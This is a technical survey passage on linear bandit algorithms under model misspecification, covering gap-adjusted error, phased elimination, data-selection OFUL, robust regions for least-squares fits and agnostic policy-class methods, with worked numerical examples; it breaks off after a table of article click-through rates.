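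The requirement that f get the maximum value right is stricter than necessary. If a model predicts every reward too high by 3, its choice of action doesn't change. Liu, Yin and Wang therefore also define a weak version, which compares only the gaps:

|(max f − f(a)) − gap(a)| ≤ ρ · gap(a) for every action a.

The predicted gap, now measured from the model's own maximum, must lie between (1 − ρ) and (1 + ρ) times the true gap. It is zero exactly when the true gap is zero, so the model and the true reward have the same best actions, but their maximum values can differ by any constant. A linear model can learn this constant if every action gets an extra feature equal to 1. The regret bound for LinUCB then has d + 1 in place of d, plus a one-time term for the size of the shift.

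### The self-bounding step

The regret analysis of LinUCB needs only a small change. Write the true reward as μ(a) = θᵀφ(a) + e(a), where θ is the coefficient vector with gap-adjusted error ρ, so |e(a)| ≤ ρ · gap(a). Let rₜ be the regret in round t, which is the gap of the chosen action aₜ. Since the model is exact at a\*,

rₜ = μ\* − μ(aₜ)
= θᵀφ(a\*) − θᵀφ(aₜ) − e(aₜ)
≤ θᵀφ(a\*) − θᵀφ(aₜ) + ρrₜ.

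The last term is the regret caused by misspecification, and it is at most ρ times the regret itself. Moving it to the left-hand side and dividing by 1 − ρ gives

rₜ ≤ [θᵀφ(a\*) − θᵀφ(aₜ)] / (1 − ρ).

The expression in brackets is what the regret would be if the linear model were exactly right. If θ lies in LinUCB's confidence ellipsoid, this expression is at most twice the bonus of the chosen action, as under realizability. The elliptic potential lemma then bounds the sum of the bonuses, so total regret is at most the usual bound multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ).

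With a uniform error, the same calculation would leave an extra 2ε on the right-hand side. This term doesn't shrink as the learner improves, so it sums to 2εT over T rounds. A gap-adjusted error contributes less as the learner chooses better actions, because the error is smaller for those actions.

### Keeping the true coefficients in the ellipsoid

The argument still has to show that θ is in the ellipsoid, even though LinUCB fits its estimate to rewards that contain the errors e(aₛ). Liu, Yin and Wang apply the self-bounding idea a second time here. The errors shift the least-squares estimate by V⁻¹Σₛ e(aₛ)φₛ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared length of this shift, measured by the matrix V that also defines the ellipsoid, is at most

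d Σₛ e(aₛ)² ≤ dρ² Σₛ rₛ².

Suppose θ was in the ellipsoid in all earlier rounds. Each rₛ is then at most 2/(1 − ρ) times that round's bonus, and the squared bonuses sum to at most 2β²d log(1 + T/d). The squared shift is therefore at most

8ρ²d² log(1 + T/d) · β² / (1 − ρ)².

This is circular, because the ellipsoid must be large enough to allow for the shift, but the bound on the shift grows with the ellipsoid's size β. The argument works only if ρ is small. For ρ = 1/(8d√log(1 + T/d)), the shift is at most about 0.35β/(1 − ρ). This leaves more than half of the ellipsoid's radius for noise in most cases, so β only has to be a constant factor larger than usual. If ρ is several times larger, the bound on the shift exceeds β, and a larger ellipsoid doesn't help.

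This calculation leads to the formal condition of the theorem. For features and coefficient vectors of length at most 1 and noise of scale 1, it is

ρ < 1 / (8d√log(1 + T/d)).

Under this condition, LinUCB has regret of order d√T/(1 − ρ) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm differs from standard LinUCB only in the constant in β, and it doesn't require ρ as an input.

The paper's introduction and conclusion state the condition more loosely, as ρ of order 1/√log T, without the factor d. The paper points out that 1/√log T is still about 0.19 at a trillion rounds, and concludes that LinUCB can tolerate a constant level of error in most practical cases. But with 20 features and a trillion rounds, the formal condition requires ρ to be below 0.0013, about 150 times smaller. At a million rounds the limit is 0.0019, so the model's error at an action 0.5 worse than the best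 can be at most about 0.001.

With such a small ρ, the factor 1/(1 − ρ) is practically 1, so the severe restriction comes entirely from the ellipsoid. The limit on ρ also falls as T grows, so any fixed ρ above zero eventually exceeds it and the theorem no longer applies. With 20 features and ρ = 0.002, this happens at about 350,000 rounds. The paper's simulation can't show whether this matters. It has a single input variable and runs LinUCB for 100 rounds after 10 random ones, and regret stops growing as soon as LinUCB starts.

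### Gap-adjusted error as corruption

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues found a more general way to use the self-bounding step. They treat the model's errors as corruption, whose total at the chosen actions is

C = Σₜ |e(aₜ)| ≤ ρ Σₜ rₜ = ρ · Reg(T).

Small regret therefore implies small C, even though the model is permanently wrong. The implication fails for C_∞, because C_∞ grows in proportion to T whatever the learner does.

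Now take any algorithm that tolerates corruption. Suppose it receives a number C′ as input and has regret of at most c₁√T + c₂C′ on the linear part of the reward, provided that C ≤ C′. If the learner could set C′ to ρ · Reg(T), the self-bounding step would give

Reg(T) ≤ [c₁√T + c₂ρ · Reg(T)] / (1 − ρ).

When c₂ρ/(1 − ρ) is at most 1/2, the second term is at most half of the left-hand side, and the regret is at most 2c₁√T/(1 − ρ). The theorem requires ρ to be at most 1/2 and at most 1/(4c₂).

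The learner has to choose C′ before it knows its regret. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues set C′ to the value at which the two bounds agree, plus an allowance for chance. For linear bandits this is of order √T, up to logarithms. They then argue by contradiction that the total error never exceeds C′. If it did, there would be a first round in which it did. The algorithm's guarantee held until that round, so its regret was small, and the total error, which is at most ρ times the regret, could not have reached C′. This argument needs a guarantee that holds after every round, not just after round T. An algorithm designed for a fixed horizon can provide one by restarting with a horizon twice as long each time the current one ends. The learner doesn't need to know ρ, as long as ρ is below the limit.

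With the randomized phased elimination algorithm, c₂ is of order d log T, so the reduction gives regret of order d√T, up to logarithms, for ρ up to order 1/(d log T). This limit on ρ is slightly lower than LinUCB's, but the reduction treats the algorithm as a black box and also applies to other problems.

One of these is reinforcement learning in a linear Markov decision process. In each episode, the learner passes through H states and takes an action in each. The probabilities of the next state are linear in d known features of the current state and action. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues let the true probabilities differ from the linear ones, and measure the error at a state and action by the total variation distance between the two distributions. They assume that any policy's expected total error over an episode is at most ρ times the gap between its expected reward and the best policy's.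 The process can therefore be far from linear in states that only bad policies visit.

If the total reward of an episode is between 0 and 1 and ρ is at most of order 1/(dH), the regret over T episodes is of order √(d³H²T), up to logarithmic factors. This was the first guarantee for gap-adjusted error in reinforcement learning. Li and Yang's locally bounded error also ignores states that policies rarely reach, but it doesn't have to shrink for good policies, so their bound has a term that is linear in the number of episodes.

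### Phased elimination and the limit 1/√d

Neither LinUCB nor the reduction tolerates the largest possible ρ. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues also give a version of phased elimination specifically for gap-adjusted error. It follows the same steps as the algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues, except that m quadruples after every phase instead of doubling, and the elimination threshold is different. Phase ℓ eliminates every action whose predicted reward is more than

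√((4d/m) log(K/δ)) + 1/2^ℓ

below the highest prediction, where δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail.

The second part of the threshold allows for model error and halves in every phase. This is safe because the errors that can affect the fit also halve. In phase 4, for example, every remaining action has a gap of at most 0.25, so the model's error at these actions is at most 0.25ρ. Least squares on the design multiplies this error by at most 2√d. With ρ = 1/(64√d), model error therefore shifts any prediction by at most 0.25/32, or about 0.008, and noise adds at most another 0.008. The best action's prediction can then be at most about 0.035 below the highest one, which is within the threshold of 0.07, so the best action remains. Any other action that survives has a gap of at most about 0.10, so in phase 5 all gaps are below 0.125 and the argument repeats with half the error.

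LinUCB's analysis lacks this advantage because the algorithm fits its model to all the data, including early rewards from bad actions, where the errors were large. Phased elimination discards those data. This wouldn't help if the error were uniform, because the errors at the remaining actions would be just as large.

Regret is of order √(dT log(K/δ)), or d√T up to logarithmic factors for infinite action sets, when ρ is at most 1/(64√d). This limit on ρ no longer depends on T.

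Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) extend the 2023 paper in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* and independently reach a similar result. They keep the phased elimination algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues, including the doubling of m, and only raise the constant in its elimination threshold from 2 to 16. Their result holds for ρ ≤ 1/(16√d), with regret of order √(dT log(KT)).

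Regret grows only logarithmically if every inferior action is worse than the best by at least Δ. Once the algorithm has eliminated every action with a gap of at least Δ, only the best action is left, and the total regret is of order d log(KT)/Δ. For d = 20, K = 1000, Δ = 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about 4,100, compared with about 20,000 from the general bound, ignoring constants. The algorithm also changes its policy only about log T times, or 13 times in this example. It fixes all the choices within a phase in advance, so a learner can carry them out in parallel.

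### Why no algorithm can go much further

Liu, Yin and Wang conjectured that a new algorithm could achieve regret of order √T/(1 − ρ) for every ρ below 1. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues disproved this using the hidden-reward example of Lattimore and colleagues. The linear function in that example is exact at a\*, the action with the hidden reward δ, and wrong by at most δγ elsewhere, where γ is the largest inner product between the features of two actions. Every other action has a gap of δ, so the gap-adjusted error is at most γ for any δ.

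With 3T actions, there are features for which γ is at most √(8 log(3T)/(d − 1)). A learner can try at most a third of the actions in T rounds, so if a\* is chosen at random, the learner misses it with probability at least 2/3 and loses δ in every round. Therefore, when ρ is at least √(8 log(3T)/(d − 1)), every algorithm has linear regret on at least one such problem.

The largest tolerable ρ is thus 1/√d, up to constants and logarithms. However, the upper and lower bounds are far apart at realistic sizes, as the following values for a million rounds show.

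| Features d | LinUCB's guarantee holds below | Phased elimination's guarantee holds up to | Linear regret is unavoidable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0019 | 0.014 | no such ρ below 1 |
| 1,001 | 0.00005 | 0.0020 | 0.35 |
| 10,001 | 0.000006 | 0.0006 | 0.11 |

The third column uses the constant from Liu, Qiao and colleagues. The last two columns differ by a factor of about 175 wherever both have a value. With 20 features, the conjecture could still be true for a million rounds, since this lower bound does not cover fewer than about 120 features.

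The lower bound also requires more actions than rounds. With far fewer actions, UCB run without the features can achieve regret of order √(KT) for any ρ. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, sketches a proof that optimistic linear algorithms have logarithmic regret on a finite action set for any ρ below 1/2. The proof adds up a regret term for every inferior action, and with 3T actions the sum exceeds T, so the result doesn't contradict the lower bound. The proof also assumes that each action's confidence interval contains its true reward, including the model's error. A linear fit shared by all actions doesn't ensure this, because data from other actions can keep an action's predicted reward wrong.

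### How realistic the assumption is

Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that gap-adjusted error may describe models whose designers paid most attention to near-optimal behaviour. The suggestion has some mathematical support when the reward is smooth with a single rounded peak. A parabola that matches the peak's height and curvature has an error proportional to the cube of the distance from the peak, while the gap is proportional to the square. The ratio of error to gap therefore goes to zero near the peak.

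The ratio can still be large farther from the best action. Suppose the farmer in the nitrogen example can choose any rate from 0 to 250 pounds, and the true profit peaks at about 193 pounds. A straight line in the nitrogen rate can't have its only maximum there, so no straight line satisfies the condition for any ρ below 1. A parabola can peak there, but even the best one has a gap-adjusted error of about 0.63, because profit falls much faster at very low rates than at high ones. That is well above the limit of ρ ≤ 0.036 that phased elimination's guarantee requires for a model with three coefficients, such as a parabola.

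The requirement at the best action is the hardest to justify. Liu, Qiao and colleagues relax it by allowing an additional error ε at every action, including the best:

|f(a) − μ(a)| ≤ ρ · gap(a) + ε.

With a wider elimination threshold that depends on ε, the regret is of order √(dT log(KT)) + ε√d·T. This bound again includes a term linear in T, which no algorithm can remove in general, because ρ = 0 gives the ordinary uniform error. For ε = 0.01 and K = 1000, the linear term exceeds the exploration term after about 190,000 rounds, ignoring constants.

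A learner can't check the assumption in advance either, because it would need to know which action is best before it could test whether the model is exact there. Even if it knew, the test would take too long. With 20 features, the limit of 0.014 allows an error of 0.0014 at an action with a gap of 0.1. Measuring one action's mean reward that precisely takes about half a million observations if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

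The assumption also excludes some harmless errors. If the farmer has only the six original rates and fits the curve that goes flat at 180 pounds, the model predicts that 250 pounds is $25 an acre worse than 200 pounds, because the extra nitrogen costs $25 and adds no yield. The true difference is about $9. The error in the gap is 1.7 times the true gap, so this curve violates even the weak version of the assumption, although it ranks the two rates correctly. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2023) shows that ordinary LinUCB can have sublinear regret even when the model's error is several times the gap.

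## Errors that leave the best action unchanged

Gap-adjusted error excludes some harmless errors, such as the nitrogen curve's error at the two highest rates. Other conditions depend more directly on whether the learner ends up with the right action. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* allows errors at every action, including the best one, if they are small compared with the smallest gap Δ. Banerjee and Gopalan allow errors of any size, but require least squares to pick the best action whatever data it receives.

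### A uniform error below half the gap

If the best function f in F has uniform error ε, a learner that chooses the action with the highest reward under f loses at most 2ε per round. Any suboptimal action loses at least Δ, so when ε is less than Δ/2, the learner's choice must be optimal.

If only one action is best, such an f also satisfies the weak gap-adjusted condition from *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*. The maximum of f is within ε of μ\*, and f(a) is within ε of μ(a). For every inferior action a, the predicted gap is therefore off by at most 2ε, and because gap(a) is at least Δ,

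|(max f − f(a)) − gap(a)| ≤ 2ε ≤ (2ε/Δ) · gap(a).

At the best action, both gaps are zero. The condition therefore holds with ρ = 2ε/Δ.

Learning f from data requires a smaller error. Phased elimination tolerates a ρ of order 1/√d, or here an ε of order Δ/√d. *On the Interplay* reaches the same threshold with a different method that also works when the available actions change from round to round. With d = 100 and Δ = 0.2, any ε below 0.1 would be harmless to a learner that knew f, but the threshold for one that has to learn f is about 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms.

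### Fitting only on informative rounds

The paper's algorithm, Data Selection OFUL (DS-OFUL), adds one rule to OFUL for choosing which observations to store. Let s(a) = √(φ(a)ᵀV⁻¹φ(a)) be the uncertainty about action a, where V includes only the stored observations. Each round has three steps.

1. The algorithm fits a linear model to the stored observations.
2. It takes the action with the highest optimistic value, which is the prediction plus β · s(a).
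3. If s is at least a threshold Γ at the chosen action, it stores the new observation. Otherwise it discards it.

With Γ = 0, the algorithm is ordinary OFUL, which stores every observation. As with kernel models, errors of size ε in n stored observations can shift the prediction for action a by up to ε√n · s(a). After many observations of the same action, another one adds almost no information, but its error still enters the fit. As n increases, the factor ε√n grows without limit and can distort predictions for actions whose uncertainty is no longer shrinking.

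DS-OFUL stops this growth. By the elliptic potential lemma, the squared uncertainties of the stored observations sum to about d, up to logarithms. Each squared uncertainty is at least Γ², so the algorithm stores at most about d/Γ² observations, however long it runs. The factor ε√n is then at most about ε√d/Γ. If Γ = Δ/√d and ε ≤ Γ, this bound is at most √d, the same order as the usual allowance for noise.

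In the example with d = 100 and Δ = 0.2, Γ is 0.02 and the algorithm stores about 250,000 observations. For ε = 0.02, the factor ε√n never exceeds 10, which is √d. With OFUL, the same factor would reach 200 after 100 million rounds.

The regret bound treats stored and discarded rounds separately. In a discarded round the regret is at most 2ε + 2βΓ, and the constants in Γ keep this below Δ. No action has a gap between 0 and Δ, so the learner must have taken the best action. All the regret therefore comes from the stored rounds. There it is at most about 2β times the sum of the uncertainties, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is of order d/Γ. With β of order √d, the total is of order

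d²/Δ,

or 50,000 in the example. The benchmark rate d√T passes this value after 250,000 rounds.

This bound doesn't grow with T, whereas the earlier bound for OFUL on exactly linear problems grew like log T. However, this bound holds only with probability 1 − δ. In the remaining cases the regret may be linear in T, so the expected regret includes a term δT. Setting δ = 1/T reduces that term to a constant, but the bound also depends on log(1/δ), so the expected regret again grows like log T.

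The constants are a bigger problem, because the theorem requires ε to be at most Δ/(2√d·ι), where ι is a logarithmic term with large coefficients. In the example, ι is about 370 for noise of scale 1, features and coefficients of length at most 1, and δ = 1%, so the error must be below 0.000027 instead of 0.02. The theorem sets Γ to this same value. With features of length 1, DS-OFUL would then discard no observations in the first billion rounds, making it identical to OFUL in any realistic experiment.

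### When the gap is unknown

DS-OFUL needs Δ to set its threshold. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* shows that SupLinUCB, an older algorithm by Chu and colleagues, gets regret of the same order without needing Δ. SupLinUCB in effect tries the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, one per level, and keeps a separate data set and fit for each level. In every round, it starts at level 1 with all available actions and does the following at level l.

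1. If the uncertainty of some remaining action is at least 2⁻ˡ, it takes the most uncertain action and stores the observation at this level.
2. If not, and the level is already fine enough for the number of rounds so far, it takes the action with the highest optimistic value and stores nothing.
3. Otherwise it eliminates, for this round only, every action whose optimistic value is more than 3β · 2⁻ˡ below the highest, and moves to the next level.

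Each level stores at most about d · 4ˡ observations, so the errors can't build up there either. An elimination may remove the best action, but the best remaining action is then worse by at most order ε√d per level. If these losses sum to less than Δ over the relevant levels, the algorithm can't have eliminated the best action. After about log(d/Δ) levels, the algorithm has eliminated every inferior action.

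The regret is again of order d²/Δ when ε is below about Δ/√d, and the algorithm uses neither Δ nor ε as an input. But it takes many rounds to fill the coarse levels, and the regret bound contains a factor of 2¹⁴. For d = 100, Δ = 0.2 and noise of scale 1, the bound exceeds a billion.

SupLinUCB still has a regret guarantee when ε is above the threshold. Takemura and colleagues analyze a similar, parameter-free algorithm and obtain an error term of order ε√d·T, up to logarithms. A learner can therefore run SupLinUCB without knowing whether the error is small compared with the gap.

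### Above the threshold

The matching lower bound uses the hidden reward of Lattimore and colleagues, with the reward set to Δ. It applies when

ε ≥ 3Δ√(8 log K/(d − 1)),

and the outcome depends on the number of rounds. While T is at most of order K, regret is of order ΔT, because the learner is still searching. Once T is larger than K, the bound is the (K/Δ) log T of UCB, up to further logarithms.

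The second case can take a long time to begin. With a million actions and Δ = 0.2, (K/Δ) log T falls below ΔT only after about 500 million rounds. With fewer than about 700 fixed actions, however, K log T is less than d² = 10,000 at a million rounds. UCB then has a better guarantee than DS-OFUL, ignoring constants, and model error cannot affect UCB's guarantee.

For d = 100 and a million actions, the lower bound applies only when ε is at least 0.63, more than three times the gap of Δ = 0.2. In the example with constant functions, the learner already has to search when ε is Δ/2, and the new bound improves on this only above about 4,000 features. The following table shows what the theorems establish for the same d and Δ, with their actual constants. The second row restates the limit ρ ≤ 1/(16√d) for phased elimination as a limit on ε, assuming that one feature is constant.

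| Uniform error | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.000027 | DS-OFUL has regret independent of T with high probability, even if the action set changes |
| Up to 0.0006 | Phased elimination has regret of order d log(KT)/Δ on a fixed action set |
| From 0.1 | With unhelpful features, regret is linear until T exceeds K |

These results don't show what happens when the model error is between 0.0006 and 0.1. The threshold is of order Δ/√d for large d, but this doesn't give its value for a problem of this size.

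### Tests of DS-OFUL

In the paper's simulations, DS-OFUL works with errors far larger than the theorem allows. They used 100 fixed actions with 16 random features, and the smallest gap was about 0.18. The error was 0.02 at every action, while the theorem would require an error below 0.00007. The results below are averages over eight runs of 10,000 rounds.

| Algorithm | Total regret | Regret in the last 1,000 rounds |
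|---|---|---|
| OFUL | 405 | 4.9 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.02 | 327 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.05 | 236 | 0 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.08 | 412 | 22 |
| DS-OFUL, Γ = 0.13 | 1,790 | 174 |
| LinUCB with the second bonus (Lattimore and colleagues) | 433 | 1.8 |
| RLB (Ghosh and colleagues) | 832 | 43 |
| SupLinUCB | 748 | 0 |

The best threshold, 0.05, is close to Δ/√d = 0.045. A higher threshold is risky because the algorithm may stop storing observations before it has found the best action. At Γ = 0.08, the standard deviation of regret across runs was 567, more than the mean, so regret was much higher in some runs than in others. OFUL did fairly well, since its regret in the last 1,000 rounds corresponds to at most 27 wrong choices. Discarding data also saved time, since DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05 took 6 seconds and OFUL took 15. LinUCB with the second bonus took more than seven hours because it recomputes a sum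 over all earlier rounds.

The paper also reports a test with photographs. In each round the learner received 512 features, computed by a neural network, for each of two pictures, a cat and a dog. Choosing the cat gave a reward of 1, so the gap Δ is 1 and Δ/√d is about 0.044. To control the error, the test used only pictures for which a linear model fitted to the whole data set was wrong by at most ε. For ε = 0.01, this left 3,791 of 25,000 pictures. Over a million rounds, DS-OFUL with Γ = 0.05 eventually did better than OFUL, and SupLinUCB's regret levelled off at a much higher value.

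With ε = 0.5, the linear model still classified all the remaining pictures correctly, but no choice of Γ gave results close to those for smaller errors. The learner thus failed to find a linear function that makes every choice correctly, even though one existed. The test provides limited evidence about practice because, for small ε, the selection of pictures removed most of the cases that are difficult for a linear model.

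### Rewards for which every fit is right

Banerjee and Gopalan drop the requirement of a small error. With a fixed action set, a least-squares fit depends on the data only through the average reward of each action and the number of times the learner has taken it. Without noise, it is a weighted fit to the true rewards, and the learner's choices determine the weights. Banerjee and Gopalan define the robust region of action k as the set of all reward vectors for which

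- action k is the best action, and
- for every choice of weights, the fitted model also ranks action k first.

Their simplest example has two actions and one feature, which is 3 for action 1 and 1 for action 2. The true rewards are 20 and 18. A fit to action 1 alone gives a coefficient of 20/3 ≈ 6.7, a fit to action 2 alone gives 18, and any mixture of data gives a value in between. Every positive coefficient ranks action 1 first, so the model always chooses correctly, even though its uniform error is 8.5, more than four times the gap of 2 between the true rewards.

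With the same features, the learner can also choose the wrong action in every round. If the rewards are 18 and 20, every fitted coefficient is again positive, so the learner takes action 1 and loses 2 each time. If the rewards are 3 and −1, the choice depends on the data. A fit to action 1 gives a coefficient of 1 and a fit to action 2 gives −1, so a learner that always follows its fit will stay with whichever action it tried first. The choice also depended on the data in the straight-line example, where a model refitted to the best policy's data chose the wrong action.

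With more features, the learner's designer would need to check only finitely many fits, even though there are infinitely many possible weightings. Forsgren (1996) showed that every weighted fit is an average of the exact fits to sets of d actions with linearly independent features. The set of coefficients that rank action k first is convex, so if all of these exact fits rank k first, every weighted fit does too.

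For example, Banerjee and Gopalan use three actions with features (2, 3), (4, 5) and (2, 1) in their experiments. Suppose the rewards are 9, 10 and 8. There are three pairs of actions to check.

| Model fitted to | Prediction for action 1 | Prediction for action 2 | Prediction for action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions 1 and 2 | 9 | 10 | −7 |
| Actions 1 and 3 | 9 | 17.5 | 8 |
| Actions 2 and 3 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
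| True rewards | 9 | 10 | 8 |

All three fits rank action 2 first, so this problem is in the robust region of action 2. The predictions can be wrong by as much as 15, and even the best linear function has a uniform error of 2.5, although the smallest gap is 1. For these features, the region consists of all problems in which the reward of action 1 is positive, the reward of action 2 is between one and three times the reward of action 1, and the reward of action 3 is between minus the reward of action 1 and the reward of action 2.

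The errors in these two examples are large because the model lacks a constant feature. Adding one would make the model fit the rewards exactly in both cases. With more actions, a constant feature does not generally give an exact fit. For instance, suppose each action has a single positive feature and all rewards are positive. Least squares then always picks the action with the largest feature, so the problem is in the robust region whenever that action is the best one, however irregular the other rewards are.

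A small uniform error doesn't guarantee that a problem is in the region, so neither condition implies the other. Suppose the single feature is 0.01 for one action and 1 for the other, with rewards of −0.01 and 1. The uniform error is about 0.02, compared with a gap of 1.01. But a fit that puts all its weight on the first action gives a coefficient of −1. The predicted rewards are then −0.01 for the first action and −1 for the second, so the action with the higher prediction is the wrong one.

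### Guarantees for epsilon-greedy and LinUCB

Both guarantees require the true rewards to lie strictly inside the region, meaning that for some margin m > 0, changing each reward by less than m keeps them inside it. The margin is necessary because the learner observes noisy averages instead of the true rewards.

Epsilon-greedy is one of the simplest bandit algorithms. In round t it takes a uniformly random action with probability 1/√t, and otherwise the action with the highest prediction. The random choices alone ensure that the learner takes each of the K actions at least about √t/K times. Each action's average reward therefore approaches its true mean. Once all the averages are within m of the truth, every fit ranks the best action first, and regret comes only from the random actions. Their expected number is at most 2√T, so the regret is of order

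Δ_max · √T,

where Δ_max is the largest gap. The size of the model's error appears nowhere in this bound.

The bound hides a possibly long initial period that depends on m. With ten actions and a margin of 0.1, the proof's bound on the probability of a wrong greedy choice stays above 1 for about 12 million rounds. The learner may do well much earlier, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

LinUCB has no forced random choices, so it may never measure some actions accurately and needs a different analysis. The usual proof assumes that the confidence ellipsoid contains a fixed true coefficient vector. Banerjee and Gopalan replace that vector with one that changes over time, the fit the learner would have obtained from its own choices without noise. The estimate differs from this noiseless fit only because of noise, so the ellipsoid contains the noiseless fit with high probability, however wrong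 the model is.

As in the standard proof, the regret according to the target sums to at most order d√T. Inside the robust region, the target always ranks the best action first by at least some amount g, the smallest predicted gap in any of the exact fits. Each wrong choice therefore uses up at least g of the total, so there are at most about d√T/g wrong choices. Each costs at most Δ_max in real reward, which gives a regret of order

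(Δ_max/g) · d√T,

up to logarithms. In the example with three actions, g is 1 and Δ_max is 2, so misspecification merely doubles the bound.

This theorem assumes that the features have length at most 1 and that the learner begins by taking d actions with orthogonal features. The more common version of LinUCB instead adds a multiple of the identity matrix to V. This is equivalent to adding d artificial observations with a reward of 0, so the test must also include exact fits that use some of them. The three-action example passes this stricter test.

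Banerjee and Gopalan prove similar results for contextual problems, with regret of order √T for both algorithms. Here the weights cover all combinations of context and action, and every fit must rank the right action first in every context. The proofs also assume a finite number of contexts, each occurring with positive probability. Epsilon-greedy needs enough data on every combination, so the theorem is of little use for a website where almost every visitor is new.

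The experiments cover epsilon-greedy but not LinUCB. For the three-action features above, Banerjee and Gopalan drew ten reward vectors from the robust region of action 2. Regret grew sublinearly for all ten, and it depended much more on the largest gap than on the model's error. A problem with an error of 9.02 and a largest gap of 12.07 had less regret than one with an error of 0.23 and a largest gap of 50.69. In the first problem, the error was nearly twice the smallest gap, which was 4.83. Experiments with two contexts gave similar results. Because all the problems came from robust regions, the experiments confirm the theorem but don't show how often a real problem would satisfy its condition.

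### How large the regions are

Banerjee and Gopalan describe the class of robust problems as broad. The regions these problems occupy in the space of rewards are unbounded, since multiplying all the rewards by a positive number changes neither the best action nor the order in which any fitted model ranks the actions. How much of the space the regions fill depends on the features and the number of actions.

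If the rewards are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the two-action problem with features 3 and 1 has a 25% probability of being robust. For the three-action features, the probability is about 32%. The probability can fall quickly as actions are added. With a single positive feature, a problem is robust only if all the rewards have the same sign and the best action has the largest or smallest feature value. For ten actions, the probability is only about 0.02%, or 10% if all the rewards are known to be positive. Real features are usually more likely to give a robust problem than this calculation suggests, because people choose features that they expect to be related to the reward.

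A different function class can make almost every problem robust. In one of Banerjee and Gopalan's constructions, the fitted function mainly has to identify the best action. A problem is then robust if its best action leads by more than a small constant that the designer can make arbitrarily small. But this class has K − 1 free dimensions for K actions, so it loses most of the advantage of using a model when there are many actions.

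A learner can't easily find out whether it is in a robust region, because the test requires the true reward of every action, and those rewards would already show which action is best. The test also becomes impractical for larger problems. With 1,000 actions and 20 features, there can be about 3 × 10⁴¹ exact fits to check.

The learner may also be unable to tell from its own data whether the model's error changes the best action. Suppose actions 1 and 2 have features 3 and 1, and the learner takes only action 1. Its model fits the observations perfectly, apart from noise, whether the two rewards are 20 and 18 or 18 and 20. The learner has no regret in the first case and linear regret in the second.

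## Regret measured against a different benchmark

Ordinary regret compares the learner with the truly best action in every round. Changing this benchmark can remove the linear term or make it smaller. Regret against the best policy in a fixed class can be sublinear no matter how the rewards depend on the context. If the benchmark includes a penalty for moving away from a given reference policy, the linear term remains, but it depends on the square of the model's error.

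### The best policy in a class

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each context. Agnostic algorithms start from a class Π of policies instead of a class of reward functions, so they have no reward model that could be wrong. Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues (2014), in *Taming the Monster*, assume only that each round's context and rewards come independently from one distribution, with rewards between 0 and 1. With high probability, their algorithm's regret against the best policy in Π is of order

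√(KT log|Π|),

up to logarithms in T. This is the benchmark rate under realizability, with the number of policies in place of the number of reward functions. For four actions, a million policies and a million rounds, it is about 7,400, ignoring constants.

The learner observes only one reward per round, so it uses importance weighting to estimate what every policy would have earned. If it took an action with probability p and observed the reward r, it credits that action with r/p and all other actions with 0. For example, an action with a reward of 1 and a probability of 10% gets a credit of 10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 1. A policy's estimated reward is the average credit of the actions it would have chosen. This estimate is correct on average for every policy, but very noisy for policies whose actions the learner rarely takes.

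Finding the policy with the highest estimated reward is called cost-sensitive classification, in which the actions are labels and each has its own reward. A classification oracle is a subroutine that solves this problem. The simplest algorithm in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) takes random actions for a while, calls the oracle once and follows the resulting policy from then on. Methods that explore uniformly have regret of order (K log|Π|)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), or about 38,000 in the example.

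To do better, Agarwal and colleagues draw a policy at random in each round from a distribution that they recompute from time to time. The distribution must satisfy two conditions:

- **Low estimated regret.** The policies in the distribution have low estimated regret on average.
- **Coverage.** For every policy π in Π, the average of 1/q(π(x)|x) is at most 2K plus an allowance proportional to π's estimated regret. Here q(a|x) is the learner's probability of taking action a in context x.

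The average of 1/q bounds the noise in a policy's estimated reward. The coverage condition therefore requires accurate estimates for policies that look good and allows rougher ones for policies that look bad. Inverse gap weighting makes a similar trade-off between actions.

### The cost of classification

The algorithm can't check the coverage condition separately for a million policies, so it uses the oracle to find the policy that violates the condition most, gives that policy more probability, and repeats this until no violation remains. This takes about √(KT/log|Π|) oracle calls over all rounds, or roughly 540 in the example. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of calls can't be much lower for this approach, because on some problems any distribution with enough coverage must include about that many policies.

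An earlier algorithm with nearly the same regret needed on the order of T⁵ oracle calls in every round. Its authors called their work the "monster paper" because of its complexity, according to *Bypassing the Monster* (2020), and later titles refer to this nickname. The algorithm in *Taming the Monster* still needs about (KT)^(3/2) steps besides the oracle calls, or 8 billion in the example.

The oracle calls are a more serious obstacle. Foster and Rakhlin point out that cost-sensitive classification is intractable even for simple classes, so implementations rely on heuristics. According to *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018), implementations typically replace the problem with weighted classification or regression. The regret bound assumes an exact oracle, so it doesn't cover these substitutes.

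Agarwal and colleagues tested a simplified version, Online Cover, on 781,265 documents. The learner chose a label for each document and found out only whether that label was right. Online Cover's error rate was 5.3%, compared with 5.1% for a classifier that saw every correct label and 12.8% for LinUCB with the features compressed to 1,000 dimensions. However, Online Cover did best with a single policy and a small, shrinking amount of random exploration, so the test is weak evidence for the value of a distribution over policies.

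### Where the misspecification goes

Suppose a website has two articles and two equally common types of visitor, with the following click-through rates.

| | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Article 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Best article for each type | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

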